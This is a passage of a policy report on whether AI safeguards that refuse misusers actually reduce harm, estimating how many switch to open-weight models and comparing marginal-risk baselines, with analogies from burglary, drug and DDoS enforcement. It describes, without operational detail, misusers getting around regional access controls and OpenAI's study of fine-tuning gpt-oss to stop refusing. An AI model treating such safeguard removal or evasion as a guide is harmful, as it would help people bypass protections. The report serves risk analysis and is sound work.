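Hugging Face had no reason to hide what happened, so this case provides details that the evidence on misusers lacks: who was refused, what they wanted, which model they chose and roughly how long the switch took. Switching evidently took little effort for a skilled organisation. Hugging Face had a working substitute within days of the refusal, in the middle of an emergency, using a model that had been out for about a month.

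However, Hugging Face already had open-weight models and staff who could run them, and a novice who gets the same refusal may have neither. A state-backed group with its own machines is much more like Hugging Face, so the case suggests that a refusal may delay such a group by only days.

Even in this case, nobody knows how much the switch reduced the quality of the analysis. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in tests of cyber ability, but no one has published a comparison of its analysis with what those models would have produced. The case therefore provides a good deal of evidence about s_k for skilled users, and much less about p_k.

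### Why some misusers stay

Some misusers go to considerable trouble to use a guarded model. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reports that the users in all five of Anthropic's biology case studies had got around controls that block access from certain regions. They could have downloaded an open-weight model without that trouble, so presumably they thought Claude was better, or easier to use once they had reached it.

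Prices on criminal markets also suggest that free models don't fully replace the ones misusers are blocked from. ReliaQuest found "higher-trust" AI accounts on sale for $140 to $600. It is unclear exactly what these accounts are, but few people would pay that much if a free download served them equally well. The substitutes that criminals buy may also disappoint them. BI.ZONE tested the most popular models without safeguards and found that none could produce a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts were well designed, but important parts didn't work, and only experienced criminals could fix them.

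Walton's explanation is essentially convenience, and habit probably matters too. The Chinese user went back to ChatGPT for routine editing two weeks after it refused him, although his reports described colleagues who had models on local machines. OpenAI also caught a Russian influence operation that had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban.

Some blocked misusers may not know about the alternatives, but there is hardly any evidence on this. Walton told Axios that forum regulars frequently compare models, so such ignorance can't be common among them. Someone who plans an attack without talking to anyone about it might know only the chatbot already on his phone.

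A misuser who stays after being blocked may keep trying. He lowers the block rate b if he eventually gets the help he wanted, and adds nothing to D if he keeps failing. Many of the reasons for staying weaken over time, as open-weight models improve and hosting companies make them easier to use.

### What developers lose sight of

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had banned accounts whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development. It used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News points out that Anthropic could detect this use partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic could not have seen their messages or banned them.

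When a blocked misuser switches to another model, the developer loses the chance to stop that person and to learn from their requests. In a study of how misusers apply AI to cyberattacks, Anthropic found that the techniques people ask for distinguish the most dangerous actors from the rest, but the product they use to reach the model does not. Finding this out required access to the requests. If the most capable misusers leave first, developers will be studying an increasingly harmless group, and may conclude that misuse is becoming less serious when it has only moved to where they can't observe it.

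Outsiders can recover little of this. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for nearly a fifth of the exposed machines it found. Even when investigators know where a machine on a home network is, there is often no company that could shut it down.

D also rises because the provider can no longer monitor misusers who leave. Suppose a misuser would succeed 10% of the time with a model that refuses nothing, but the provider's monitoring catches 30% of such misusers before they do harm, which lowers his chance to 7%. If the provider then adds refusals, and he moves to an unmonitored open-weight model that gives him a 4% chance, he keeps 57% of his original chance (4 / 7). A calculation that ignored monitoring would give 40% (4 / 10). If monitoring caught more than 60% of misusers in time, his chance under monitoring alone would be below 4%, and refusals that drove him to the open-weight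 model would increase it.

These rates are invented, and there are no public figures on how many misusers monitoring catches in time. The example also overstates the loss, because a refusal can prompt an investigation, as in Anthropic's virus case, and a rival company may monitor its hosted model too.

### Open-weight models in recent and expected attacks

If many misusers had moved to open-weight models, we might expect more attacks or more severe ones. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) looks at what happened after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had argued a few weeks earlier that, more than a month after the release, there was little public evidence of much change. In his view, even an open-weight release of Anthropic's Mythos in April would have sped up existing cybercrime trends without causing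 a disaster.

A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. At the end of the month, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might have been the wrong word. He also notes that he is not a cybersecurity expert. His argument concerns total harm, which is a poor guide to switching. Attacks take time to prepare and to come to light, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. The harm reported in the month after a release therefore doesn't show whether many misusers switched. The disclosures are especially hard to interpret because defenders also use AI to find flaws.

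Discussion of AI-enabled terrorism is still mostly about attacks that have not happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Distributors matter for switching because they decide how easily a blocked misuser can find a modified copy of an open-weight model. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong. These predictions don't measure how many misusers switch today, but they give investigators a reason to record, after the first such attack, which models the attacker tried and which refused.

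## What do other fields show about displacement?

Nobody has counted what blocked AI misusers do next, but researchers have measured what happened when police, governments and companies closed other routes to harm. They can rarely follow individuals, so they compare how far harm fell on the blocked route with how far it rose elsewhere. The rise divided by the fall is an estimate of the displacement ratio, D. If burglaries drop by 50 on one housing estate and go up by 10 next door, D is 0.2.

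### Burglary and other local crime

Evaluations of locks, cameras and similar measures mostly contradict the common objection that criminals will just move round the corner. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police forces, summarises a 2009 review by the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers. They collected more than 200 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. Of these, 102 contained some evidence on whether crime had moved, which gave 574 separate observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations, and in 27% crime also fell where the measure had not targeted it.

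The 26% measures how often any crime moved, so it does not estimate D, which depends on how much crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, less crime is usually displaced than prevented, so D is normally below 1. The Center treats the review's percentages as a general guide because the reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was consistent with displacement.

When crime also falls outside the protected targets, criminologists call it a diffusion of benefits. On the Kirkholt estate in England, extra protection for some houses reduced burglaries across the whole estate. Diffusion makes D negative. If, for example, burglaries fell by 50 in the protected houses and by 10 in the others, D would be −0.2, and the total benefit would be 20% larger than the reduction in the protected houses alone. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, offer two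 explanations: offenders don't know how far the new risk extends, and they exaggerate how much less rewarding the crime has become.

Studies of this kind can miss crime that moves a long way. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed evaluations that looked for changes in nearby areas. A burglar who drove to another town or took up online fraud would not appear in such data, so the true D for local crime is probably somewhat higher than the studies suggest.

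### Airport metal detectors

Terrorist groups can choose between methods as well as places. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to test whether six policies had changed which methods these groups chose. Their statistical model predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of all types. It then estimates how much the numbers shifted when a policy began, beyond what the earlier pattern would explain.

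After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, became more common. Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources* that groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do, so when one kind of attack requires more resources, they move to similar kinds, including ones that metal detectors don't prevent.

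D was therefore above zero, but we cannot measure its size by counting attacks, because attacks differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a policy prevents ten attacks that would have killed one person each, and the group instead carries out five others that kill four each. D is 0.5 if we count attacks and 2 if we count deaths. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that a shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have reduced the number of recorded incidents while increasing the harm to people.

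Evidence on whether counter-terrorism measures displace attacks is thin. A Public Safety Canada summary of a systematic review reports almost no high-quality evaluations of such measures. It says metal detectors reduce hijackings, but describes a shift to other attacks only as a possibility.

### A safer pill and a deadlier drug

In the case of the painkiller OxyContin, the harm seems to have returned in full. People who misused the drug often crushed the pills to inhale or inject them. In 2010 the manufacturer introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. It immediately replaced the old one, according to Penn LDI, a health research institute. This built-in safeguard did make the pills harder to misuse.

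Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for when trends in opioid consumption and heroin deaths changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall because each death the reformulated pill prevented was matched by a heroin death, which puts D at about 1.

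In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) reached a similar conclusion by comparing states. If the new pill caused the rise in heroin deaths, the rise should have been largest in states where misuse of the old pill had been most common, and it was. They found less evidence that total opioid deaths had fallen in those states.

D can equal 1 even if most users did not switch. If heroin were four times as deadly per user as the old pills, and the new pill led a quarter of users to move to heroin and the rest to stop, deaths would stay level.

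Both studies mainly cover people who were already misusing opioids. The new pill might also have prevented some people from starting, a benefit that would take years to appear. But overdose deaths kept rising in the following years, so any such benefit was too small to reverse the trend.

### Chemicals for making drugs

Governments also try to keep drug producers from getting the chemicals they need. In mid-1995, US authorities disrupted the supply of chemicals for methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) reports that, as a result, the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and methamphetamine use among arrestees dropped by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

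Users do not seem to have moved to other drugs in large numbers. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reports that hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, while those for alcohol rose slightly. But the methamphetamine market largely recovered, with prices high for only four months and purity, admissions and arrests close to their old levels within 18 months.

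A temporary effect can still be worth having. If the 50% fall in hospital admissions had faded steadily over 18 months, the total number avoided would have equaled four and a half months of usual admissions.

Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who attribute the initial success to the fact that very few companies supplied the chemicals. They doubted that governments could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, but a later control on cocaine did better than they expected. In 1989 the United States regulated a chemical that cocaine producers used, and supply fell for one or two years. Production of a close chemical substitute surged in the early 2000s, and the government regulated that too in 2006. Giommoni and colleagues report that past-year cocaine use then dropped by 32%, with little or no recovery for at least five years. Regulating the substitute seems to have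 caused this longer decline, although other events may have contributed.

The review by Giommoni and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 interventions it covered were effective. Some of the 23 failures involved chemicals that producers weren't using, and others affected only small producers. In the rest, suppliers found new sources or routes, which this report counts as displacement.

One study comes unusually close to measuring D directly. When US states restricted the sale of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine, domestic production became at least twice as expensive, and imports from Mexico replaced much of the lost supply. Freylejer and Orr (2023) estimated that these imports cancelled 62 to 83% of the price increase the laws would otherwise have caused, so D, measured by price, was between 0.62 and 0.83.

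Not everyone agrees that the price rose. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) found that similar state laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but the published study detected no change in price or consumption. If that is right, D was closer to 1. A government that counted only closed laboratories would have missed this displacement, much as a developer does when it counts only blocked requests.

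### Attack services that came back within a day

The most detailed recent evidence comes from online crime. For as little as a few dollars a month, people with no technical skill can hire a service to carry out DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when police in several countries acted against these services. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success.

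In December 2022 the police seized the websites of 48 services, about half of those operating at the time. Twenty-five of them returned under new addresses, typically within 19 hours. The researchers counted attacks in four ways, including with decoy machines that attackers tried to exploit. Attacks fell by 20 to 40% but recovered within about six weeks. The seizures may not have caused all of that drop, because attacks often dip around Christmas. When the police seized 11 services in May 2023, all of them returned, half within 42 hours, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

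Most customers did not follow the old services to their new addresses, where traffic was 80 to 90% lower than it had been on the original sites. Attacks recovered anyway, apparently because small new services had opened. Someone who looked only at the seized services would have concluded that the operation was a lasting success.

If the seized services had been responsible for half of all attacks, a 30% fall in the total would imply that D was 0.4 at first, because two fifths of the blocked attacks happened through other services instead. Six weeks later, D was about 1.

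Displacement can also help the authorities if they control the place people move to. After police seized AlphaBay, an illegal market on the dark web, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, not knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring it.

An earlier campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency tried to discourage customers instead of closing services. From December 2017 to June 2018, people in Britain who searched for DDoS services saw advertisements warning that DDoS attacks were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. A warning like this can reduce displacement because it applies to every service a person might use.

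### When most of the harm comes back

These estimates cover almost the whole range from slightly negative to 1.

| Blocked route | How researchers measured the harm | Rough value of D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crime in protected places | Crimes nearby | Usually well below 1, sometimes negative |
| Hijacking | Number of attacks of each type | Above 0, size unclear |
| Making methamphetamine from cold medicines | Price | 0.62 to 0.83 |
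| Diverted chemicals for methamphetamine | Hospital admissions | Lower at first, near 1 after 18 months |
| DDoS services | Number of attacks | Lower at first, about 1 after six weeks |
| Crushable OxyContin pills | Deaths | About 1 |

It is hard to tell from the table alone what makes D high or low, because the fields differ in so many ways. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Heroin deaths rose most after the OxyContin change in areas where people already had better access to heroin and other opioids. The cold-medicine laws raised methamphetamine prices by 30 to 35% near the Mexican border and by 40 to 55% in the areas farthest from it. In both cases, losing the blocked route mattered less to people who had a good substitute nearby.

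How committed people are probably affects displacement too, though the evidence is less direct. The second round of DDoS seizures cut traffic to the revived sites by 70%, but traffic recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that the less committed customers had left after the first round. People dependent on opioids also had a strong reason to look for another source, while a burglar who finds a house locked can often give up.

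How quickly suppliers recover seems to determine how long the benefit lasts. Methamphetamine producers had to find new sources of chemicals, which took months. The DDoS operators needed little more than a new web address. With practice, they cut the typical time between registering a new address and getting the service back online from eight hours after the first seizures to two hours after the second.

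In the risk model, a close substitute raises the chance of success after switching (p_k), commitment among blocked users raises the share of them who switch (s_k), and fast suppliers raise the rate at which they find a substitute (λ).

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Open-weight models spread more easily than any of the substitutes in these studies. Drug producers need more chemicals for every batch, so controlling those chemicals gives the authorities repeated chances to interrupt production, whereas a misuser needs to download a model only once. The most durable success with cocaine came from regulating the substitute, and regulators lose that option once a developer has released a model's weights.

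This suggests a high D for any task that open-weight models already do well. For harder tasks, a misuser depends on a handful of companies, as methamphetamine producers did in 1995, and has no equally good alternative if all of those companies have strong safeguards. The safeguards' effect may also fade in a similar way, and it might fade faster, since open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on cyber tests after four to seven months, while the methamphetamine market took up to 18 months to recover.

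But the methamphetamine that returned was the same drug, whereas closed AI models keep improving, so we should expect their safeguards to have a series of temporary effects on increasingly difficult tasks. The total harm these safeguards prevent depends on how much more damage misusers could do with each improvement.

Many of the worst harms also require skill, materials or access that no model provides. This limits what a misuser achieves by switching but does not necessarily lower D. Suppose a misuser has a 10% chance of success with the guarded model's help and 4% with an open-weight model's. If he also needs a material that only one misuser in five can get, the chances drop to 2% and 0.8%. Total harm is much lower, but his chance with the open-weight model is still 40% of his chance with the guarded one.

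D falls only if the weaker model also makes the other steps harder. That is more likely for a novice than for an experienced chemist, because a novice might waste materials he can't replace if the model doesn't explain what went wrong in an experiment.

Controls on materials have an advantage over safeguards on a model because they affect a misuser whichever model he uses. The drug studies show that such controls can work when few companies supply the material and drug producers can't easily replace it.

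AI safeguards might also produce a diffusion of benefits. Someone who loses an account may assume that other companies are watching too, and a person who knows only one chatbot may take its refusal as a sign that they all refuse. Both would fit Clarke and Weisburd's first explanation, uncertainty about how far the risk extends. Criminals who compare models on forums are less likely to have this uncertainty, and it could fade as people learn which models refuse. Nobody has measured this effect for AI.

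The drug and DDoS markets are probably the best guide to fraud and routine cybercrime, where misusers act repeatedly for money and sellers compete to serve them. They are a poorer guide to someone planning a single act of violence. Organised terrorist groups are more like the attackers in Enders and Sandler's data, but those attackers were choosing between types of attack, while a blocked AI misuser may only need a different tool to plan the same attack. Switching tools is a smaller change, so D could be higher.

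Researchers could also use these studies' methods to measure displacement in AI misuse. When a developer strengthens its safeguards on a known date, researchers could use data that doesn't depend on the developer to count scams or intrusions, as Vu and colleagues did with attacks. They could also follow Alpert and colleagues and compare groups that had relied heavily on that developer's model with groups that had not. If the groups that had relied on it did no less harm afterwards, D would be close to 1. This approach needs enough incidents to show a change, so it could work for fraud but not for attacks that are very rare or have never happened.

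## Against which baseline should a safeguard be judged?

When a rival company releases a strong model with weak safeguards, the displacement ratio D rises, so a careful developer's safeguard removes less risk. Some people accept this result because blocked misusers can switch to the rival's model. Others object that every company could then point to the others' models and conclude that its own safeguards hardly matter. The two sides disagree mainly about the counterfactual baseline, the situation we compare a model or safeguard with to estimate its effect on risk.

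### One model, five baselines

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk under a baseline, so it can't be calculated until someone chooses the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several options. A developer can compare its new model with human performance, the world at an earlier date, its own previous model, a competitor's model, having no AI at all, or the best open-weight model available at the time.

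Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt the same attack, and 100 of them would succeed with a new model that has no safeguards. The table gives invented figures for how many would succeed if they had only the baseline. The competitor's model is almost as capable as the new one, and its safeguards stop hardly anyone.

| Baseline | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Successes the new model adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
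| No AI | 10 | 90 |
| The technology of 2023 | 15 | 85 |
| Today's open-weight models | 40 | 60 |
| The developer's previous model | 70 | 30 |
| A competitor's model with the safeguards it has | 98 | 2 |

The model makes success ten times as likely as it is with no AI. It also adds two successes to the 98 that occur with the competitor's model, so it looks almost harmless when that model is the baseline.

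With the same numbers, a perfect safeguard that blocks all 1,000 people prevents two successes if they all move to the competitor. It would prevent 60 if the competitor had an equally good safeguard and the blocked people had to fall back on open-weight models, and 90 if no other AI model existed. Choosing a baseline therefore means assuming something about what other developers do.

Percentage increases can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The severity of the harm matters too, since two extra successes in 1,000 attempts would be minor for credit card fraud but terrible for an attack that kills thousands.

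Developers do not agree on a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry association, reports that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Microsoft included already available open-weight models in its baseline and Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools. These policies have since changed, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes the baselines as varied. Two companies' reports of a "small marginal risk" therefore may not be comparable.

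### The case for comparing with what already exists

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for measuring marginal risk, which here means the risk of deliberate misuse that open-weight models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues argue that without this comparison, researchers can look at the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. For example, one might report that an open-weight model gives accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, and another might reply that the information is already on the internet.

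Their framework has six steps. The analyst:

1. names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
2. estimates the risk that exists without open-weight models
3. describes the defences that already exist
4. looks for evidence of what open-weight models add
5. considers how easily society could defend itself against the addition
6. states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions

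Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They say that none of those six could show on its own that open-weight models had increased the risk, but they do not say that the six were wrong.

They also applied the framework to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because open-weight image models made such pictures much easier to produce than photo-editing software did, and some ran on an ordinary phone. So comparing a model with existing alternatives does not always favour releasing it.

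The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024, and by October 2026 an open-weight model was producing working exploits for Firefox. An estimate of marginal risk can become outdated when models or defences improve, or when the baseline moves. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change with the technology.

An analyst can compare an open release with today's world, or with a hypothetical closed release in which the developer keeps the weights and offers the model as a service. The second comparison depends on how well the service's safeguards work, so the analyst can't assume that the closed release would be safer.

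Comparing a model with its alternatives is also more practical than estimating its absolute risk. Williams and colleagues point out that absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, but that it is often possible to say one model is more dangerous than another. The 2025 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues described a broad consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way. It also allowed that a release could lower risk if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

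Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its marginal risk and leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. They therefore do not regard it as a complete guide to release decisions.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Earlier open-weight developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are of little use for judging a model whose refusals a skilled user can remove, so OpenAI tried to measure the worst that someone could do with the weights.

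OpenAI's researchers acted as an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They retrained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and made it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with two kinds of existing model.

One comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A retrained gpt-oss that remained less capable than o3 would presumably be below that level too. The other comparison was with three open-weight models that misusers could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

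In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that manuals leave out, and did worse on the other three in-house tests. It was the most capable open-weight model overall, though usually by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, did slightly better than DeepSeek's model at spotting errors in laboratory protocols, and was statistically indistinguishable from all three rivals on long written answers. It was clearly ahead of them only on a new troubleshooting test. On four other tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

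In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The special training made little difference, apparently because the model was limited by its ability to carry out long tasks rather than by its hacking knowledge. In simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what was already available. They say these results contributed to the decision to release the model. In this report's terms, a misuser's p_k would have been about the same without gpt-oss, so withholding the weights would have prevented little.

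That argument depends on how fair the comparison was. OpenAI retrained its own model but not its rivals', so it probably underestimated what misusers could already do with those models. This error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, and correcting it would strengthen the case for release.

A weakness in the other direction is that the analysis considers only test scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may also differ in how easy they are to run or retrain. If two models score the same but one is far easier to use, releasing the easier one helps people who could not manage the other. It might also matter that OpenAI is better known, though the tests could not measure that.

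The results also depend on which rival models existed at the time. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its tests compare gpt-oss with only one of the three open-weight models. The retrained model scored higher than human experts on the long written questions about biological threats, so anyone who used only that human baseline would have called it a dangerous advance. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

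OpenAI relied more on the comparison with existing models than it had in earlier releases, because it could do so little after making the weights public. But that could also be a reason to rely on the comparison less, since a developer that cannot undo a release has more reason to worry about the total risk it leaves behind.

### How small additions accumulate

If ten models in a row each beat the last by 4 points, scores will rise by 40 points in total, even though a lead of 3 to 5 points seems too small to stop any single release. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

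*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) centres on the choice between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems and might, for instance, assume the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline applied. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

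Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, and ten successive releases each add exactly that much. The risk after the tenth is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times the original, an increase of 63%. Every release followed the rule. If the rule had instead allowed a total of 25% above the starting point, the fifth release would have broken it, because 1.05⁵ is about 1.28.

A stricter limit on each release does not solve the problem. If the limit were 2.5%, developers could split each release into two smaller ones, and 20 releases at that limit would raise the risk by 64%. If six companies each released two models a year, and each release raised the risk 5% above the last, the risk would grow by 80% a year. A limit on growth would have to cover the total increase across the whole industry over a set period.

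The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep", and Bengio and colleagues warn about the same accumulation. The Forum adds that a single irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone. In the table above, the competitor's badly guarded model raises the baseline from 40 successes to 98, so any later model of similar strength appears to add almost no risk.

However, the compounding calculation assumes that each release gives misusers something they did not have. If six companies release equally capable models in the same month, a misuser gains a lot from the first and very little from the other five, so multiplying by 1.05 six times would exaggerate the danger. The risk from misuse depends more on the best model misusers can get than on the number of models, which a comparison with existing alternatives takes into account.

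Risk creeps up because the rule allows each new system to add a little. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A rule like that also compares each new system with what already exists, but it allows no increase in risk, so small increases cannot accumulate. It would still not protect against someone who ignored it.

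There is also the moral objection that other people's recklessness is a poor excuse for one's own. Its force depends partly on how the harm comes about. Suppose two laboratories each have an independent 2% chance per year of leaking a dangerous virus. The second laboratory raises the chance of at least one leak from 2% to almost 4%, so it cannot claim that its marginal risk is small because the first is careless too. But if two AI models give the same misuser the same help, he can carry out his attack with either, so the second developer can truthfully claim that its model adds little risk. It is less clear that this excuses the developer, since the first one can say the same.

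### When two providers enable the same harm

Suppose A and B are the only two AI model providers, and their models are equally good. Without safeguards, misusers cause 100 units of harm a year. If one provider blocks a misuser, the misuser immediately switches to the other, and nobody can do harm without AI.

If only one of A and B has a perfect safeguard, everyone uses the other and the harm stays at 100. If both have perfect safeguards, the harm falls to zero.

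How much A's safeguard contributed depends only on which safeguard we count first, because the safeguards and the harm are the same either way. If we suppose that A acted before B, then A removed nothing and B removed 100. If we suppose that B acted first, then A removed the 100.

The problem also arises when neither provider has a safeguard. Each can truthfully say that its own failure to add one made no difference, because misusers would have gone to the other, yet the two failures together caused all the harm.

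Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold all five owners liable, because in such cases they do not require proof that a particular defendant's conduct was necessary for the harm. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims if several models contributed to the same harm, though they do not offer a full legal analysis.

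The problem can arise even when safeguards are imperfect and switching is incomplete. Suppose a misuser tries three providers, and each independently has a 50% chance of failing to stop him. The probability that at least one helps him is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If one provider made its safeguard perfect, that probability would fall to 75%, so each company can say that its model adds only 12.5 percentage points to the risk. Those three contributions total 37.5 points, so the companies' marginal figures leave out the other 50 points of risk.

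### Sharing the credit

Game theorists have a standard way to divide a joint result, called the Shapley value after the economist Lloyd Shapley. It takes every order in which the participants could have acted, works out what each one added in each order, and averages the results. With two equal providers, A adds nothing in one order and 100 in the other, so its share is

(0 + 100) / 2 = 50

B also gets 50. With three equal providers, only the last safeguard added removes any harm. Each provider is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

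The method also works if one model is more useful to misusers than the other. Suppose misusers would cause 100 units of harm with A's model but 40 with B's, and they all use A's model unless it blocks them.

| Order in which the providers add safeguards | Removed by A | Removed by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 60 | 40 |
| B, then A | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 80 | 20 |

A gets four fifths of the credit, which seems fair because its model is the more dangerous one. The shares always add up to the total, so no harm goes unassigned. An insurer, a court or a government could use such a division to split the cost of a disaster among providers.

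A cannot use the shares to decide what to do next. If B has no safeguard and will not add one, A's safeguard removes 60 units. If B already has one, A's removes 100. It does not remove 80, A's share, in either case. With two equal providers, a share of 50 could lead A to put 30 units' worth of effort into a safeguard that removes nothing because B never adds one.

To decide whether to add a safeguard, A has to estimate whether B will have one. If the providers are equal and B has a safeguard with probability q, A's safeguard removes 100q on average. A should estimate q as it will be once A has acted, which may be higher than before if B follows A's example or a regulator requires B to match it. Suppose each safeguard costs 30 and B will follow with probability 0.2. A then pays 30 to remove 20 on average, so acting alone isn't worth the cost. If both providers agree to add safeguards and keep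 the agreement, they pay 60 in total and remove 100.

If two providers judge safeguards strictly by marginal risk, neither has reason to add one while the other has none, because blocked misusers can switch. Each provider's choice is correct taken separately, but together their choices leave both in the worst outcome. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that safeguards do not work.

Not all blocked misusers switch to another model or method, so a single safeguard usually removes some risk. But the closer the substitutes are to the safeguarded model, the more the safeguard's effect depends on other providers' safeguards.

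### Different decisions, different baselines

Forecasting harm means estimating the total. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines that risk as the expected amount of harm over a stated period. The forecaster has to describe the models, substitutes and defences that will exist during that period, but needs a baseline only to work out how much of the harm is due to AI. The natural baseline is then a world without AI, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts with that comparison.

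A forecast of a safeguard's effect must also account for improvements in the alternatives. Suppose the first table's example had no lax competitor and blocked misusers relied on open-weight models. A perfect safeguard would at first prevent successes at a rate of 60 a year. If a better open-weight model arrived after six months and raised the baseline from 40 to 90 successes a year, that rate would drop to 10. Over the year the safeguard would prevent 30 + 5 = 35 successes. A forecast that assumed the baseline would stay at 40 would predict 60, which is 25 too high.

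When deciding whether to release a model, a developer should compare it with what misusers could use if it were not released. Existing open-weight models belong in that baseline, because nobody can recall them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is often unclear whether the developer's own earlier models count. It seems reasonable to include those with public weights and exclude those the developer could still withdraw, because otherwise a company could use one risky service to justify the next.

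Deciding whether the baseline should include models that competitors have not yet released is harder. A developer that ignores them may overstate how much lasting harm it prevents by delaying its own release. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if every developer counts them, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. This concern is not only theoretical, because several companies' policies already refer to what competitors do. A developer could reduce the danger by basing its decision on models that are already public and separately reporting what it expects competitors to release.

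Even a well-chosen baseline cannot settle a release decision alone, because the benefits matter too. Tse and colleagues also caution that a comparison on the day of release does not establish how much harm the model could cause later. They recommend new tests whenever the developer materially changes the model, its tools or how it is released.

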